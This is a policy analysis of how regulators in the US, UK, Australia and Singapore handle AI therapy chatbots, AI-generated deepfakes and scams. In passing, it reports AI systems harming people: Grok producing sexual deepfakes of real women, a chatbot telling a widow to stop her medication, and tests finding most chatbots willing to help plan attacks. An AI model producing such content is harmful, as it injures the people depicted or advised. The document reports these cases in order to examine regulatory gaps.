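Some state legislatures have passed laws specifically about AI and therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws differ greatly in what they cover and who enforces them, so the word "ban" can be misleading.

*Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) compares four states that were among the first to act. Illinois regulates how clinicians use AI, Utah regulates the technology as a consumer product, and Nevada and New York do some of both. The article is a single-author viewpoint in *JMIR Mental Health*, so it can't show what is typical of the country.

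| State | Main approach | Who enforces the law | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Clinical use | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | $10,000 per violation |
| Utah | The technology | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada | Both | A state health division for AI providers, licensing boards for clinicians | $15,000 per violation for AI products |
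| New York | The technology, with a clinical bill pending | Attorney general | $15,000 per day |

The penalties are hard to compare because the states count violations differently, and how a regulator counts could matter far more than the figure in the statute. The Illinois maximum would be $10,000 if Emilie's 45,500 interactions counted as one violation, but $455 million if each counted separately.

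In August 2025, Illinois put its professional regulator in charge of enforcing a law that restricts therapists' use of AI in diagnosis, treatment decisions and conversations with patients. The law does not cover physicians, so if a psychologist and a psychiatrist used the same tool with the same patient, only the psychologist would risk a penalty under it. Aldhalimi also doubts that licensing boards, which often consist of clinicians and members of the public, have the technical knowledge to judge AI systems.

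The Illinois law probably reaches beyond clinical practice to therapy chatbots, since it forbids companies to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Ruder counts it as a ban on therapy chatbots, and Dechert describes it as restricting AI from providing mental-health services. Aldhalimi argues that a purely clinical law leaves patients free to go home and use an unregulated chatbot, which seems to understate what the Illinois law covers. A company can still try to avoid the law by calling its product a companion.

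Utah's law, in force since May 2025, allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, restricts advertising and bans the sale of identifiable health data. A company that adopts certain clinical safety measures gains a legal defence if the state accuses it of a violation. As Aldhalimi points out, this makes the safety measures voluntary. To qualify, the company must describe how licensed clinicians took part in developing the chatbot, but the law doesn't define meaningful involvement, so a brief consultation might be enough. The law gives Utah's consumer officials little basis for objecting to bad therapy, although they are well placed to spot false advertising.

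Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI to deliver mental-health care, and AI from doing the work of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers. The law covers psychiatrists as well as other clinicians. The state's health division deals with AI companies, while the boards discipline clinicians who misuse AI. This is a sensible division of expertise, but the widow's original problem remains. If nobody knows whether her counsellor was a therapist using software or software alone, nobody knows whether the health division or a board should act first.

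New York could also end up splitting responsibility between two agencies. Since November 2025, its AI companion law, which the attorney general enforces, has required operators to remind users that they are talking to an AI and to refer people at risk of suicide to help. Under the pending clinical bill, the commissioner of education would enforce the rules on therapy, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. Aldhalimi warns that some uses of AI could be covered by neither office. It is also possible that both offices would be responsible and each would wait for the other to act.

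### State licences and federal tests

The maker of a chatbot that legally provides therapeutic support in Utah would have to change it before offering it in Nevada. Aldhalimi wants Congress to set minimum national standards for consumer protection, medical devices and health data, while states keep their authority over who may practise. The article's own example suggests this might not be enough. Federal law requires many insurers to cover mental health on the same terms as physical health, but federal and state officials share enforcement, and Aldhalimi reports that access to care still varies considerably between states.

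Regulating medical devices is also becoming harder to distinguish from regulating medical practice. Traditionally the FDA decides whether a scalpel is safe to sell, and a state board decides who may operate with it. In its August discussion paper, the FDA suggested testing AI somewhat as medical schools test doctors. Testing a scanner that reads X-rays in this way is still testing equipment. But a therapy chatbot has no separate practitioner, so if the FDA examines its competence and lets it treat patients, the approval looks a lot like a national licence to practise.

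The FDA could reply that it has always judged whether a device works, and that its authorisation doesn't license the device to practise a profession. That describes its powers fairly, but it doesn't settle what happens when federal device rules and state licensing rules conflict. Illinois makes no exception for tools the FDA has reviewed, so a therapy chatbot could meet every federal requirement and still be illegal there. Federal law bars states from adding certain safety requirements of their own to medical devices, and it gives the strongest protection to devices that have gone through full approval. A court would have to decide whether a rule about who may provide therapy counts as a device requirement.

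In December 2025, the Trump administration also issued an executive order telling the Department of Justice to create an AI Litigation Task Force, which can challenge state laws that impede federal AI priorities. The order can't override a state law itself, since only Congress or a court can do that. Aldhalimi argues that the order set the stage for a court challenge to Colorado's first general AI law, which the state is replacing with a weaker one, and that safety requirements in Utah, Nevada and New York could be challenged next.

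Fear of such a lawsuit may discourage some legislatures, but it has not stopped all of them. New York's senate passed its chatbot bill five months after the order, and Colorado is on Ruder's list of states that ban therapy chatbots. The order is also of little use against the Pennsylvania case, because the Medical Practice Act applies to anyone who falsely claims to be a doctor, and federal lawyers would struggle to describe it as a law against AI.

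## Why could the UK regulator investigate X but not the Grok app?

Pennsylvania's medical board could sue over a chatbot because its law covers anyone who poses as a doctor. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, had a narrower law. The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates how content spreads between people and barely covers content that a chatbot makes for one person. When people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual deepfakes of real people at the start of 2026, Ofcom could investigate the social network X, where the images spread. It could not investigate xAI over illegal images that people made in the separate Grok app.

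### Three categories and one image

The Act covers three kinds of online service. User-to-user services, such as X, let people share content with each other. Search services search several websites or databases. The third kind publishes pornographic content, and its main duty is to keep children out with effective age checks. In a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple sites, and it can't generate pornography.

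Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover much of what the chatbot produces. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) points out that the duties on illegal content apply only to material that another user may encounter or that appears in search results. If a chatbot that can search the web generates a picture without searching, the picture is not search content, even if the chatbot searched the web for an earlier request.

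Suppose a man gives Grok a photograph of a colleague and asks it to undress her. If he does this through Grok's account on X and the picture appears publicly, other users can see it, so X's duties apply. The law firm Katten notes that the Act treats an AI-generated image shared on such a platform the same as one a person made. So Ofcom doesn't have to establish how the man produced the picture.

Now suppose he makes the picture in the standalone app and keeps it on his phone. No other user can encounter it and Grok did not search for anything, so the Act does not require xAI to prevent it. If the picture is pornographic, xAI must check that he is an adult, but he is 40 and would pass, so the check does not protect his colleague.

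| What happens to the image | Category that applies | What Ofcom can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account posts it on X | User-to-user | Whether X assessed the risk and removes such images quickly |
| The man makes it in the Grok app, then posts it on X | User-to-user, once he posts it | X's conduct, but not xAI's |
| He makes it in the app and keeps it, and it is pornographic | Pornography provider | Whether xAI checks users' ages |
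| He makes it in the app and keeps it, and it is not pornographic | None | Nothing |

The police could pursue the man, because creating or requesting such an image became a crime on 6 February. The new offence doesn't help Ofcom, whose powers concern companies.

Treating public and private images differently makes some sense, since a picture seen by thousands of people usually does more damage than one on a single phone. But the man can make his picture public with one message, and xAI is the company best placed to prevent it from being made.

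People already knew about chatbots when Parliament left them out of the Act. ChatGPT had been available for nearly a year when the Act received royal assent, the final step in making a law, on 26 October 2023. Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer, thinks "loophole" is too mild a word for this omission, because legislators built the whole Act around limiting the spread of content.

Ofcom had taken a broader view in an open letter of November 2024, which Rei-Anderson quotes. It told companies that if a site lets users create chatbots and offer them to others, anything those chatbots produce is "user-generated content" under the Act. This would cover a site like Character.AI. Rei-Anderson doubts this reading, because a reply in a private chat is still not something another user may encounter, and a company could use the same argument against the letter. The letter doesn't flatly contradict the February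 statement, since the Grok app raised a different question.

### How long the gap has lasted

The government knew before the Grok scandal that chatbots might need new rules. According to Ofcom's statement, the Secretary of State for technology told a Commons committee on 3 December 2025 that the government would look at how to regulate them. A week later, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, asked lawmakers to point out any gaps in the Act (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*). Someone may well have noticed the problem earlier, so the count below starts from the latest plausible date.

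| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Secretary of State's evidence on chatbots | |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X about Grok | 33 |
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom opens its investigation into X | 7 |
| 3 February 2026 | Ofcom announces that it can't investigate image creation in the Grok app | 22 |
| 2 March 2026 | Government tables an amendment to close the gap | 27 |
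| 29 April 2026 | The amended bill receives royal assent | 58 |
| 8 December 2026 | Government opens a consultation | 223 |
| 26 January 2027 | Consultation closes | 49 |
| Later in 2027 | Government lays regulations before Parliament, if it keeps to its plan | Unknown |

The consultation ends 357 days after Ofcom's February statement. Parliament was fairly quick, taking 58 days to get from amendment to law. The longest wait, 223 days, came after ministers had received the power they asked for.

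The delay is awkward for the government because speed was one of its main arguments for the new power. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) told Parliament that the power would let ministers "move quickly" after consulting, without waiting for another suitable bill. The legal category can't explain all of the later delay. Ministers were also running a large consultation on children's lives online, which closed in May, and responsibility for online safety moved to another department during the year. Either could have taken months.

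The regulations might not take effect as soon as Parliament approves them. Ofcom may need to write guidance and a code of practice, and consult on both. The original Act's duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, nearly 17 months after Parliament passed it. Chatbot rules should take less time because Ofcom can adapt what it has already written, but enforcement could still begin well after the regulations appear.

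Ofcom explains its pace by saying it has to consult, gather evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*). Smith, who writes a blog on internet law, thinks a system that required Ofcom to write dozens of statutory documents was always likely to take years.

### What data-protection law adds

The data-protection regulator, then still the ICO, opened an investigation into both X and xAI on the day Ofcom announced the limits of its own powers. Data-protection law applies when an organisation processes information about an identifiable person. It doesn't depend on the distinction that stopped Ofcom, because a photograph of the colleague is personal data whether it is posted on X or stored only on one man's phone.

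Computing's *How many regulators does it take to tackle deepfake pornography?* sets out two questions for the ICO: whether xAI had a lawful basis for using people's images to train its model, and whether it built in enough safeguards to stop Grok from turning personal data into sexual images. According to Ofcom, the ICO's investigation covers the development and use of Grok, including whether the companies handled data lawfully, fairly and openly.

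If the companies broke the law, the regulator can order them to change how they process personal data and fine them up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An order to add safeguards to Grok could do more to protect future victims than removing one picture from X. The regulator can't award the colleague compensation, but she could sue for it.

Data-protection law also offers little protection when a harmful image doesn't show a real person, or when a chatbot's advice causes harm. In the widow's case, the regulator would have no obvious power over the sentence "you should stop taking your tablets".

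Rei-Anderson cites the ICO's investigation as a reason not to rush into extending the Online Safety Act. That is a fair point about pictures of real people, but data-protection law would be an odd way to deal with a chatbot that helps someone plan an attack.

The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from features they add. The Commission could therefore examine how X introduced Grok, but its case, like Ofcom's, started from the platform.

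### Where the investigations stand

X responded to Ofcom fairly quickly. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to reply. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Governments and the press in many countries were also criticising X that week, so X was not responding to Ofcom alone.

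The legal process has been much slower. Ofcom sent X binding demands for information in January, and in February it announced an audit in which its researchers would test the service from accounts Ofcom controlled. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes the audit as covering X and "Grok on X", which leaves out the separate Grok app.

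The latest update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) is dated 14 October, about nine months after the case opened. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the duties that specifically protect children, without making a finding on them. It is now focusing on X's duties to protect people from illegal content.

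Ofcom has not yet issued a provisional decision. If it does, X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. X could then face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom planned to give another update before the end of 2026. In February, it was also considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks for pornography.

The Information Commission has taken over the data-protection case, which has no known result so far.

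Ofcom clearly had jurisdiction over X from the start, but after nine months of investigation it had not reached a decision. Even if the Act had covered the Grok app in January, the app's victims might still be waiting for one. But Ofcom could have demanded documents from xAI about illegal images, and xAI might have changed the app under that pressure, as X changed the Grok account.

### A ministerial power or a new crime

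The government and its critics in the House of Lords agreed that the gap existed. In a letter of 2 March, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) admitted that the Act had "an uneven application" to generative AI. Their amendment let the Secretary of State extend the Act to more AI services by regulation.

Baroness Kidron, a peer who belongs to no party, wanted to make it a crime to supply an unsafe chatbot. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) gives the text of one proposed offence, which would have covered anyone who created or supplied a chatbot that promoted terrorism, suggested tactics or targets for real-world violence, or encouraged activity that threatened public safety. Supplying a chatbot without assessing these risks would also have been an offence, as would identifying a risk and failing to act on it before release. The maximum sentence would have been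 five years in prison. Related amendments dealt with content harmful to children.

Kidron's best argument was that when a child comes to harm, parents have no perpetrator to report, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police don't treat a chatbot as a person. A criminal offence would have given the police a company to investigate. It would also have made somebody responsible for the harm, which was the issue in the widow's case.

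Kidron also objected that although the ministerial power applied to any internet service capable of generating AI content, officials had told her that they meant to narrow this later and couldn't guarantee what the final rules would cover. The power was also limited to illegal content. She described the plan to take a power, consult and then regulate as "kicking the problem down the road".

The minister Sarah Jones replied in the Commons that regulation would be more effective and proportionate than criminal law, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate on 14 April. She said regulation would also apply to companies abroad, and would cover image generators and talking toys, which Kidron's amendments would miss. The point about image generators is strong because, for adult users, the proposed offences concerned terrorism, violence and threats to security or public safety, so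 they would not have covered the Grok images of women that had exposed the gap.

The draft offence was also broad in another way. Kidron told the Lords that eight of ten chatbots tested by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had been willing to help plan attacks. Read literally, the offence might therefore have made most chatbots on the market illegal to supply. The text made no exception for a company that had taken careful precautions and still failed to prevent a bad answer.

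Jones's argument about foreign companies is less convincing. A regulator can have power over a company abroad and still struggle to use it. The American message board 4chan, for example, rejects Ofcom's jurisdiction.

Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, thought the government's approach was too narrow because it focused on removing illegal content instead of requiring companies to design safe products. She argued that no one waits for an aircraft to crash before considering its safety features. The power does allow rules on how companies design AI services, but only to deal with illegal content or with people using the services to commit serious offences.

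On 18 March the Lords voted for both remedies. They backed Kidron's terrorism offence by 203 votes to 148, according to de Wolfe, writing for the radio station LBC, and the government's power by 83 to 64. The government resisted the offences in the Commons and instead offered a progress report by the end of the year. Kidron complained of "process, not action" and asked the Lords to insist on the amendments, which would have sent the offences back to the Commons. On 16 April the Lords declined by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

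### What the final Act contains

Several law firms have described the result wrongly. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the Act creates an offence of making or supplying a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content, and Wiggin says the same. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still treated the offence as a proposal on 11 June, six weeks after the bill became law.

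The offence is not in the Act because the Lords dropped it on 16 April. The firms may have relied on the March version of the bill. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) correctly states that the Act creates crimes of making or supplying tools designed to produce child abuse images or fake intimate images, but that for chatbots in general it "only lays the groundwork".

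That groundwork is section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 April. It lets the Secretary of State amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit "priority offences", which are serious crimes listed in that Act. Ministers can impose duties on AI companies, exempt some kinds of service and give Ofcom powers to investigate and fine, but they can't change the Act's definition of "harm".

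Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, because a minister can use it to rewrite an Act of Parliament. Both Houses must approve the regulations, so Kidron's claim that Parliament would have no oversight of them goes too far. But the Houses normally have to accept or reject such regulations as a whole, so a peer who liked most of a draft couldn't amend the rest.

Section 249 requires a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless ministers have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. The government now plans to do that in 2027, so the report is still due.

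### What the new rules might miss

The consultation covers image, video and audio generators as well as chatbots, and tools that act on a user's behalf, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement from DCMS, the department now responsible. Once a service is fully covered, its provider will have to assess the risk that it produces illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Such rules would let Ofcom investigate the man's private picture, or at least the company that supplied it.

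Rei-Anderson doubted in February that extending the Act would work well. The Act's risk assessments cover how easily and widely content may spread, which makes little sense for a conversation between one person and a machine. But Rei-Anderson wrote this a few days before the government published its amendment, which lets ministers write new duties for AI services instead of copying the old ones.

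Two of Rei-Anderson's other worries are harder to answer. A company might feel obliged to monitor private conversations for illegal content, and people tell chatbots things they would not post on X. A site such as Hugging Face might have to assess every model it hosts. Ministers could exempt such sites, but anyone looking for a model without safeguards might then go there.

The limit to illegal content will matter most for emotional-support chatbots. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* warns that the power doesn't cover dangerous but legal material. The law firm's example, content that encourages suicide, is a poor one because the government counts it as illegal.

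The widow's chatbot is a better example. Telling someone to stop taking an antidepressant is probably not a crime, even if it causes harm. If the chatbot was standalone and never searched the web, Ofcom has no power over that advice today, and regulations made under section 248 would probably not give it any. A separate law passed on the same day lets ministers restrict children's access to online services, but it would not cover the widow because she is an adult.

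## Who handles a scam that may have used AI?

In the United States, many agencies can act on part of such a scam, but none is responsible for all of it. Whether the scammer used AI makes little difference. A victim's chance of getting money back depends much more on how they paid, how soon they reported the scam and whom they told. Australia, Britain and Singapore have each tried to settle in advance who must act or pay, and none of their schemes requires anyone to find out whether a voice was cloned.

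### One call and one transfer

Suppose a retired teacher gets a phone call from someone who sounds like his granddaughter. She is crying and says she has hurt someone in a car accident and needs $9,000 for bail within the hour. He wires the money to an account at another American bank. That evening his granddaughter calls, and he learns there was no accident. He has no recording of the first call, and the voice could have been an AI clone or a stranger crying convincingly.

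| Part of the scam | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The call | FCC | Trace it and fine a caller who faked the number |
| The lie | FTC or a state attorney general | Sue the people behind it, usually after many complaints |
| The transfer | His bank, the bank's supervisor and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Try to recall the money, or pass on a complaint |
| The theft | FBI, Secret Service or Homeland Security Investigations | Try to freeze the money, then find and prosecute the thief |

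The FCC's ruling that a cloned voice is "artificial" applies only to the first row, and even there the agency wouldn't need the ruling if the caller had faked his number.

The teacher mostly wants his $9,000 back. Federal law generally doesn't require a bank to refund a payment that its customer authorised, even if somebody tricked him into it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Protection* (2025). If the scammer had instead cloned the teacher's voice and fooled the bank into sending the money, the payment would have been unauthorised and the bank might have had to cover some of the loss. The same software could lead to either result, depending on whether it deceived the customer or the bank.

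Reporting quickly matters even more. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze domestic transfers, and it told GAO that it recovers 80% of the money when victims report within 24 hours and none when they report within 72. The team only takes transfers that meet certain criteria, including a minimum amount. FinCEN, a Treasury office, runs a similar programme for money that has gone abroad, but only for victims who complain to one of four law-enforcement agencies. A report to the FTC does not by itself start either process, so the teacher could easily make a sensible complaint there and still miss the first 24 hours.

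GAO staff tested the complaint process by posing as victims. They bought gift cards or wired money, then sent seven complaints to each of the CFPB, the FBI and the FTC within three days of paying. The CFPB forwarded three of its seven to the companies involved and said it couldn't forward the rest. The FBI acknowledged the complaints through its website but did not follow up. The FTC emailed advice and a reminder that it doesn't resolve individual complaints.

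One gift-card company froze the card and told the supposed victim to ask the FTC for a refund, but the FTC told them to ask the company. Another company sent a cheque for the balance.

Seven invented complaints can't show how agencies usually behave, and neither the FBI nor the FTC had a duty to reply. But the gift-card case illustrates how an agency can have jurisdiction over a harm without being responsible for resolving it. The FTC could have sued a scammer over that card but had no obligation to find out what happened to the money.

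Victims also often misclassify their own cases. The FBI used to ask people to choose the type of crime on its complaint form, and officials told GAO that most chose the wrong one, which could send a complaint to the wrong place. Analysts now determine the type from the victim's account. Victims would probably be even less accurate if the form asked whether AI was involved, because they usually have no way of knowing.

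### Thirteen agencies and no total

GAO found at least 13 federal agencies working against scams, eight of which take complaints from the public. GAO found no government-wide strategy for this work, and none of the agencies knew of one. It found four strategies on related subjects, such as illicit finance and organised crime. One was the FBI's two-page cyber strategy, but FBI officials said scams were not among the cases it addressed.

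GAO explained that no agency could deal with scams alone and no law required any agency to lead. Nearly a year later, on 25 March 2026, a GAO director told Congress that there was still no strategy, no common definition of a scam and no government-wide total (Bagdoyan, 2026, *Consumer Protection*).

The total is missing partly because of how agencies record complaints. At GAO's request, the FBI estimated that it received about 589,000 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion. The CFPB counted 3,210 complaints that might concern scams on payment apps, but it had no figure for losses because its form has no separate box for the amount. The FTC's database received 2.6 million fraud complaints in 2024, with losses of more than $12.5 billion, but its fraud category includes more than scams.

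Adding these figures would not give a national total, because the FBI sends many of its complaints to the FTC's database and the sum would count some victims twice. The FTC's database alone isn't complete either, because the FBI withholds some complaints, including those filed on behalf of businesses.

Most victims never complain. The FTC has estimated that consumers may have lost as much as $158.3 billion to fraud in 2023, including unreported cases, which is 15 times the FBI's figure for scams that year. Much of the gap comes from assumptions about victims who didn't complain, and the FTC's estimate covers more kinds of fraud, but the gap gives some idea of how little can be concluded from complaint figures.

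The agencies disagree about what counts as a scam. A working group set up by the Federal Reserve defined a scam as "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain". The FBI considers this too broad because it describes fraud in general, while the FTC considers it too narrow for its purposes because the FTC Act covers conduct that the definition leaves out.

### Sixteen recommendations

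GAO made 16 recommendations in April 2025. One was for the FBI to lead a government-wide strategy. The other 15 were the same five recommendations made to each of three agencies. The table shows the agencies' answers, including the updates they sent GAO in October and November 2025.

| Recommendation | FBI | FTC | CFPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead a government-wide strategy | Agreed | Not asked | Not asked |
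| Collect data in a consistent way | Agreed | Will look for improvements | Waiting to see what the others do |
| Estimate its own scam complaints and losses | Agreed | Will review its categories | Waiting |
| Help produce one national estimate | Refused | Says it already publishes fraud estimates | Waiting |
| Adopt a common definition | Refused | Objects to the Federal Reserve's version | Waiting |
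| Measure whether its anti-scam education works | Refused | Neither agreed nor disagreed | No comment |

The FBI refused a common definition partly because of the breadth of the Federal Reserve's wording. It also said that it has no power to make other agencies adopt one and that agencies work under different statutes, so any shared definition should come from voluntary agreement.

The point about power is true, but GAO had asked the FBI only to work with the others, which the bureau said it was willing to do. The point about statutes is weaker, because a definition used for counting wouldn't change what anyone may prosecute. The FBI could keep its existing crime types and add a label for scams, much as it already labels complaints that mention AI.

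In official correspondence, the FBI said it didn't want to take staff away from investigations to work on the national estimate, and suggested that an agency such as the FTC was better placed to lead. The FTC was also concerned about diverting staff from enforcement. The CFPB told GAO that it would be prudent to watch the FBI and the FTC before deciding whether to do anything, which is the kind of waiting described by the volunteer's dilemma.

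Their reluctance is understandable. An analyst who spends a year estimating unreported scams doesn't catch any scammers, and a better national total would not return the teacher's $9,000. But Congress can't easily tell whether any anti-scam programme works if nobody knows whether losses are rising.

FTC officials also told GAO that no single agency has jurisdiction over every kind of fraud and scam. They are correct, as the table of the teacher's scam shows. But one agency could still be responsible for the problem. It could take the first report, get the bank transfer frozen and answer for what happened next, even if it couldn't prosecute the thief or fine the phone company.

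The FTC thought a government-wide strategy could help overcome the limits on each agency's jurisdiction, if it came with significant resources. Treasury officials were less hopeful, because so many law-enforcement agencies have overlapping mandates. The FBI agreed to lead the strategy and said it would need a working group, changes to the law, help from companies and more money. In March 2026 Bagdoyan complained that the three agencies had not said whether they had begun any of their planned steps.

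### An executive order and four bills

The agencies sent those updates before President Trump signed Executive Order 14390 on 6 March. The order, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (White House, 2026), directed five departments to write an action plan within 120 days and to set up a unit to coordinate federal work against online crime. That unit is the closest the government has come to naming a lead since GAO's first report.

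The order, however, targets foreign criminal organisations, not all scams. It leaves every agency's legal authority unchanged and doesn't mention the FTC, the CFPB or the FCC. If the man who called the teacher was working alone from a flat in Cleveland, the new unit would have no obvious reason to take the case. When the complaint arrives, nobody knows whether the caller was in the US or abroad, so this division of work also depends on a fact that officials must first establish.

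On 19 November the Justice and Homeland Security departments announced a Threat Disruption Center to carry out part of the order. Greig (2026), in *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*, reported that it will help sort victims' complaints and share intelligence with companies almost immediately, so that they can pause payments or take down websites. TRM Labs, which supplies the centre's technology, said it had already acted against more than 1,600 scam sites. This could help someone like the teacher more than a prosecution two years later, provided his complaint reaches the centre on the first day.

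Five days later the Justice Department (2026) said its prosecutors had acted in more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants since the order. These numbers include guilty verdicts and sentences, many of which probably came from investigations that began before March, so it is unclear how much of this activity the order caused.

Congress has produced several proposals, each with a different agency in charge. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of one of them, said "No agency has been told to own it", which is almost how GAO described the problem. Her bill would have the FTC convene a task force with the Justice Department and other members including the FBI, the FCC and the Treasury, according to Bracken (2026), in *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts*. Bracken does not list the CFPB as a member, although it is one of the three agencies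 that publish complaint figures.

The TRAPS Act would put the Treasury in charge of an advisory panel on payment scams. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Wants a New Payment-Scam Task Force* (2026) notes that the panel would have to send Congress reports and recommendations, but the bill doesn't require any agency to act on them. Another House bill would have the State Department chair a task force on overseas scam compounds, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The House Wants a Scam Task Force* (2026). That bill doesn't mention the Justice Department's Scam Center Strike Force, which has more than 150 staff and had already been running for a year.

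Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, wants a new White House office to coordinate federal, state and private efforts against financial fraud and write a "lexicon of fraud" so that agencies use the same terms (Schoeff, 2026, *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud*). The lexicon would provide the common definition that GAO requested, and an office close to the president might have more success than the FBI in getting other agencies to accept it.

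| Proposal | Who would lead | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Task Force on Scam Prevention Act | FTC, with the Justice Department | A House subcommittee approved it on 1 September |
| TRAPS Act | Treasury | A House committee approved it 49–0 on 16 September |
| Task force on scam compounds | State Department | Before the House |
| National Office for Scam and Fraud Prevention | White House | Introduced in the Senate on 18 November |

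There is a case for each of the five candidates for the federal lead, including the FBI, which GAO chose. For example, the Treasury knows how money moves, and the FTC has the complaint database. But the president had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, and Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, warned that the administration had undermined the agency. A task force led by a weakened agency might accomplish little.

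The four proposals also focus on coordination. Even if Congress passed all four, the teacher would still have to choose among several complaint forms, and his bank would have no general duty to refund him.

### Three schemes abroad

Australia, Britain and Singapore have gone further in deciding who must do what, but their schemes differ enough that the teacher would fare differently under each.

Australia set up its National Anti-Scam Centre inside its competition and consumer regulator on 1 July 2023. The centre gives people one place to report scams, shares what it learns with police and companies, and coordinates efforts to stop active scams, but it doesn't replace the police. Its annual report, *Targeting scams*, combines figures from five bodies, including the police reporting site and the financial exchange through which banks share data. Australia therefore has the single yearly total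 that GAO wants for the United States, though it misses people who tell nobody.

The Australian parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It is meant to require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, but the duties begin only when the government applies the framework to an industry. A company that fails in these duties can face penalties and may have to compensate the victim, though refunds are not automatic. More than a year later, in 2026, the Australian advocacy group Consumer Action complained in its statement *Wrong direction* that the framework was still "gathering dust".

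In Britain, the victim's bank is the first to handle a scam. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to another British account. The customer's bank pays the refund, then recovers half from the bank that received the money. The initial limit was £85,000 per claim, and the bank could deduct up to £100. The scheme excludes card payments, cash and transfers abroad. A bank can also refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

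Making the receiving bank pay half is the cleverest part of the rule, because scammers need accounts to collect money and the bank now has a reason to look for them among its customers. The usual objection is that customers may take less care if they expect a refund. Phone companies and social networks also pay nothing under this scheme, even when the scam began with them. American banks made a similar point to GAO, asking for an approach that included telecoms and social media companies.

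Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, covers a much smaller set of cases. It applies to phishing scams in which the victim enters login details on a fake website and the criminal then takes money without permission. Banks and phone companies each have a list of duties, such as sending payment alerts and filtering scam texts. If the bank failed in its duties, it pays. If only the phone company failed, it pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss.

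| | Australia | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A company that failed in its duties, once the framework applies to it | The sending and receiving banks, half each | The bank if it failed, then the phone company, otherwise the customer |
| What the scheme excludes | Losses where no company was at fault | Cards, cash, transfers abroad and gross negligence | Payments that the victim authorised |
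| What the teacher would get | Perhaps compensation, if his bank or phone company was at fault | Probably a refund | Nothing |

None of these countries would decide the teacher's claim based on whether AI had imitated his granddaughter. British officials would ask how he paid and how careful he was. In Singapore, it would matter that he sent the money himself.

Singapore's exclusion is large. Victims of investment and romance scams usually send the money themselves, and in Australia those two types made up about 45% of reported losses in 2025, according to the breakdown in Capital Brief's *Australians reported nearly $2.2b in scam losses in 2025*. A rule like Singapore's is easy to apply partly because it leaves out many of the expensive cases. Its advantage is that everyone can check the list of duties after a loss, whereas "gross negligence" leaves room for argument.

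### Did Australia's centre reduce losses?

GAO cites Australia as evidence that a lead body and a strategy can work. The Australian government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported losses from 2022 to 2023, and Bagdoyan repeated the figure to Congress in March 2026. The trend is less clear over the longer period covered by Scamwatch's *Targeting scams report* page.

| Year | Reported losses (A$ billion) | Change on the year before |
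|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8 | |
| 2022 | 3.1 | Up about 70% |
| 2023 | 2.7 | Down 13.1% |
| 2024 | 2.0 | Down 25.9% |
| 2025 | 2.18 | Up 7.8% |

The improvement seems to have come largely after the centre opened halfway through 2023, which supports the claim. According to GAO, the centre reported that losses in the last quarter of 2023 were 43% lower than in the same quarter of 2022. If that quarter of 2022 was an average one, this fall alone would lower the annual total by nearly 11%, which is most of the 13.1%.

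It also followed a rise in losses of about 70% between 2021 and 2022, and a figure that has just jumped like that often falls back whatever the government does. Comparing later years with the 2022 peak makes the centre look as good as possible. The National Anti-Scam Centre says, accurately, that losses in 2025 were 29.7% below the peak, but they were also about 20% above the 2021 level.

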